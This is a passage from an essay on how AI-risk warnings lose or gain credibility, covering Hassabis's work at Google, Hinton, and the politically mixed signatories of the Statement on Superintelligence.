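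Hassabis's warnings may be sincere, but they also suit a company that wants to look responsible, and strict rules might hurt smaller rivals more than they hurt Google. The best way to judge him is probably by what he does. When DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014, its founders obtained a promise that the military would not use its technology. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of Google's new AI principles, which dropped the company's earlier pledge not to build AI for weapons. He argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. That position is respectable, but it weakens his credibility in any appeal against autonomous weapons.

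Research on climate scientists suggests that audiences care whether a speaker's conduct matches the speaker's warnings. van Sebille and colleagues describe experiments in which a scientist lost a great deal of credibility when people heard that the scientist's carbon footprint was large. Building frontier AI while warning about it is a much greater inconsistency than taking a few flights. Hassabis could reply that the technology would arrive anyway and that careful people should build it. Hinton has used much the same excuse for his life's work, telling the New York Times in 2023, "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

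### Politically mixed coalitions

If most of the damage comes from seeming to take a side, organisers have a good reason to recruit from both. The Statement on Superintelligence is the clearest attempt to do so. Its signatories included Hinton and other laureates, Prince Harry and Meghan, Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. With Bannon and Beck on the list, conservative radio hosts could not plausibly dismiss it as a front for the Democratic Party, as some dismissed Francis.

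Signatories from opposing parties may not cancel out each other's effect on credibility. In Zhang's experiment, Nature's endorsement of Biden lowered trust in the journal among Trump's supporters several times more than it raised trust among Biden's. If people react to signatories in the same way, Bannon's name may lose more trust among Democrats than it gains among Republicans, and Rice's may lose more among Republicans than it gains among Democrats. A mixed list could then be less credible to both parties than a list of scientists alone. But Nature endorsed a candidate, while Hinton only signed the same statement as Bannon, and people may well judge him less harshly for that.

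The coalition's breadth made it look less serious. The Associated Press and the Guardian both named Harry and Meghan in their headlines, but no laureates. Readers who knew nothing else about the statement could easily have taken it for a celebrity cause. The celebrities may have widened the audience, but their signatures don't help officials judge whether the risk is real.

Organisers could also look for people whom both parties already respect. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which a message that drew on NASA's credibility persuaded even conservatives to reject a misleading claim about Arctic ice. Kennedy and Kikuchi found that Americans have about as much confidence in the military as in scientists. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, also signed the Statement on Superintelligence. His signature probably offers much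 of the same protection as Bannon's, with less risk of putting off half the audience.

Whether the ridicule is worth it depends on what a campaign needs. A treaty needs 67 votes in the American Senate, more than either party is likely to have by itself, so a campaign for one can accept some jokes about royalty to keep AI from becoming a Democratic cause. A campaign that wants to convince a government's science adviser would do better with a short list of people who have studied the problem.
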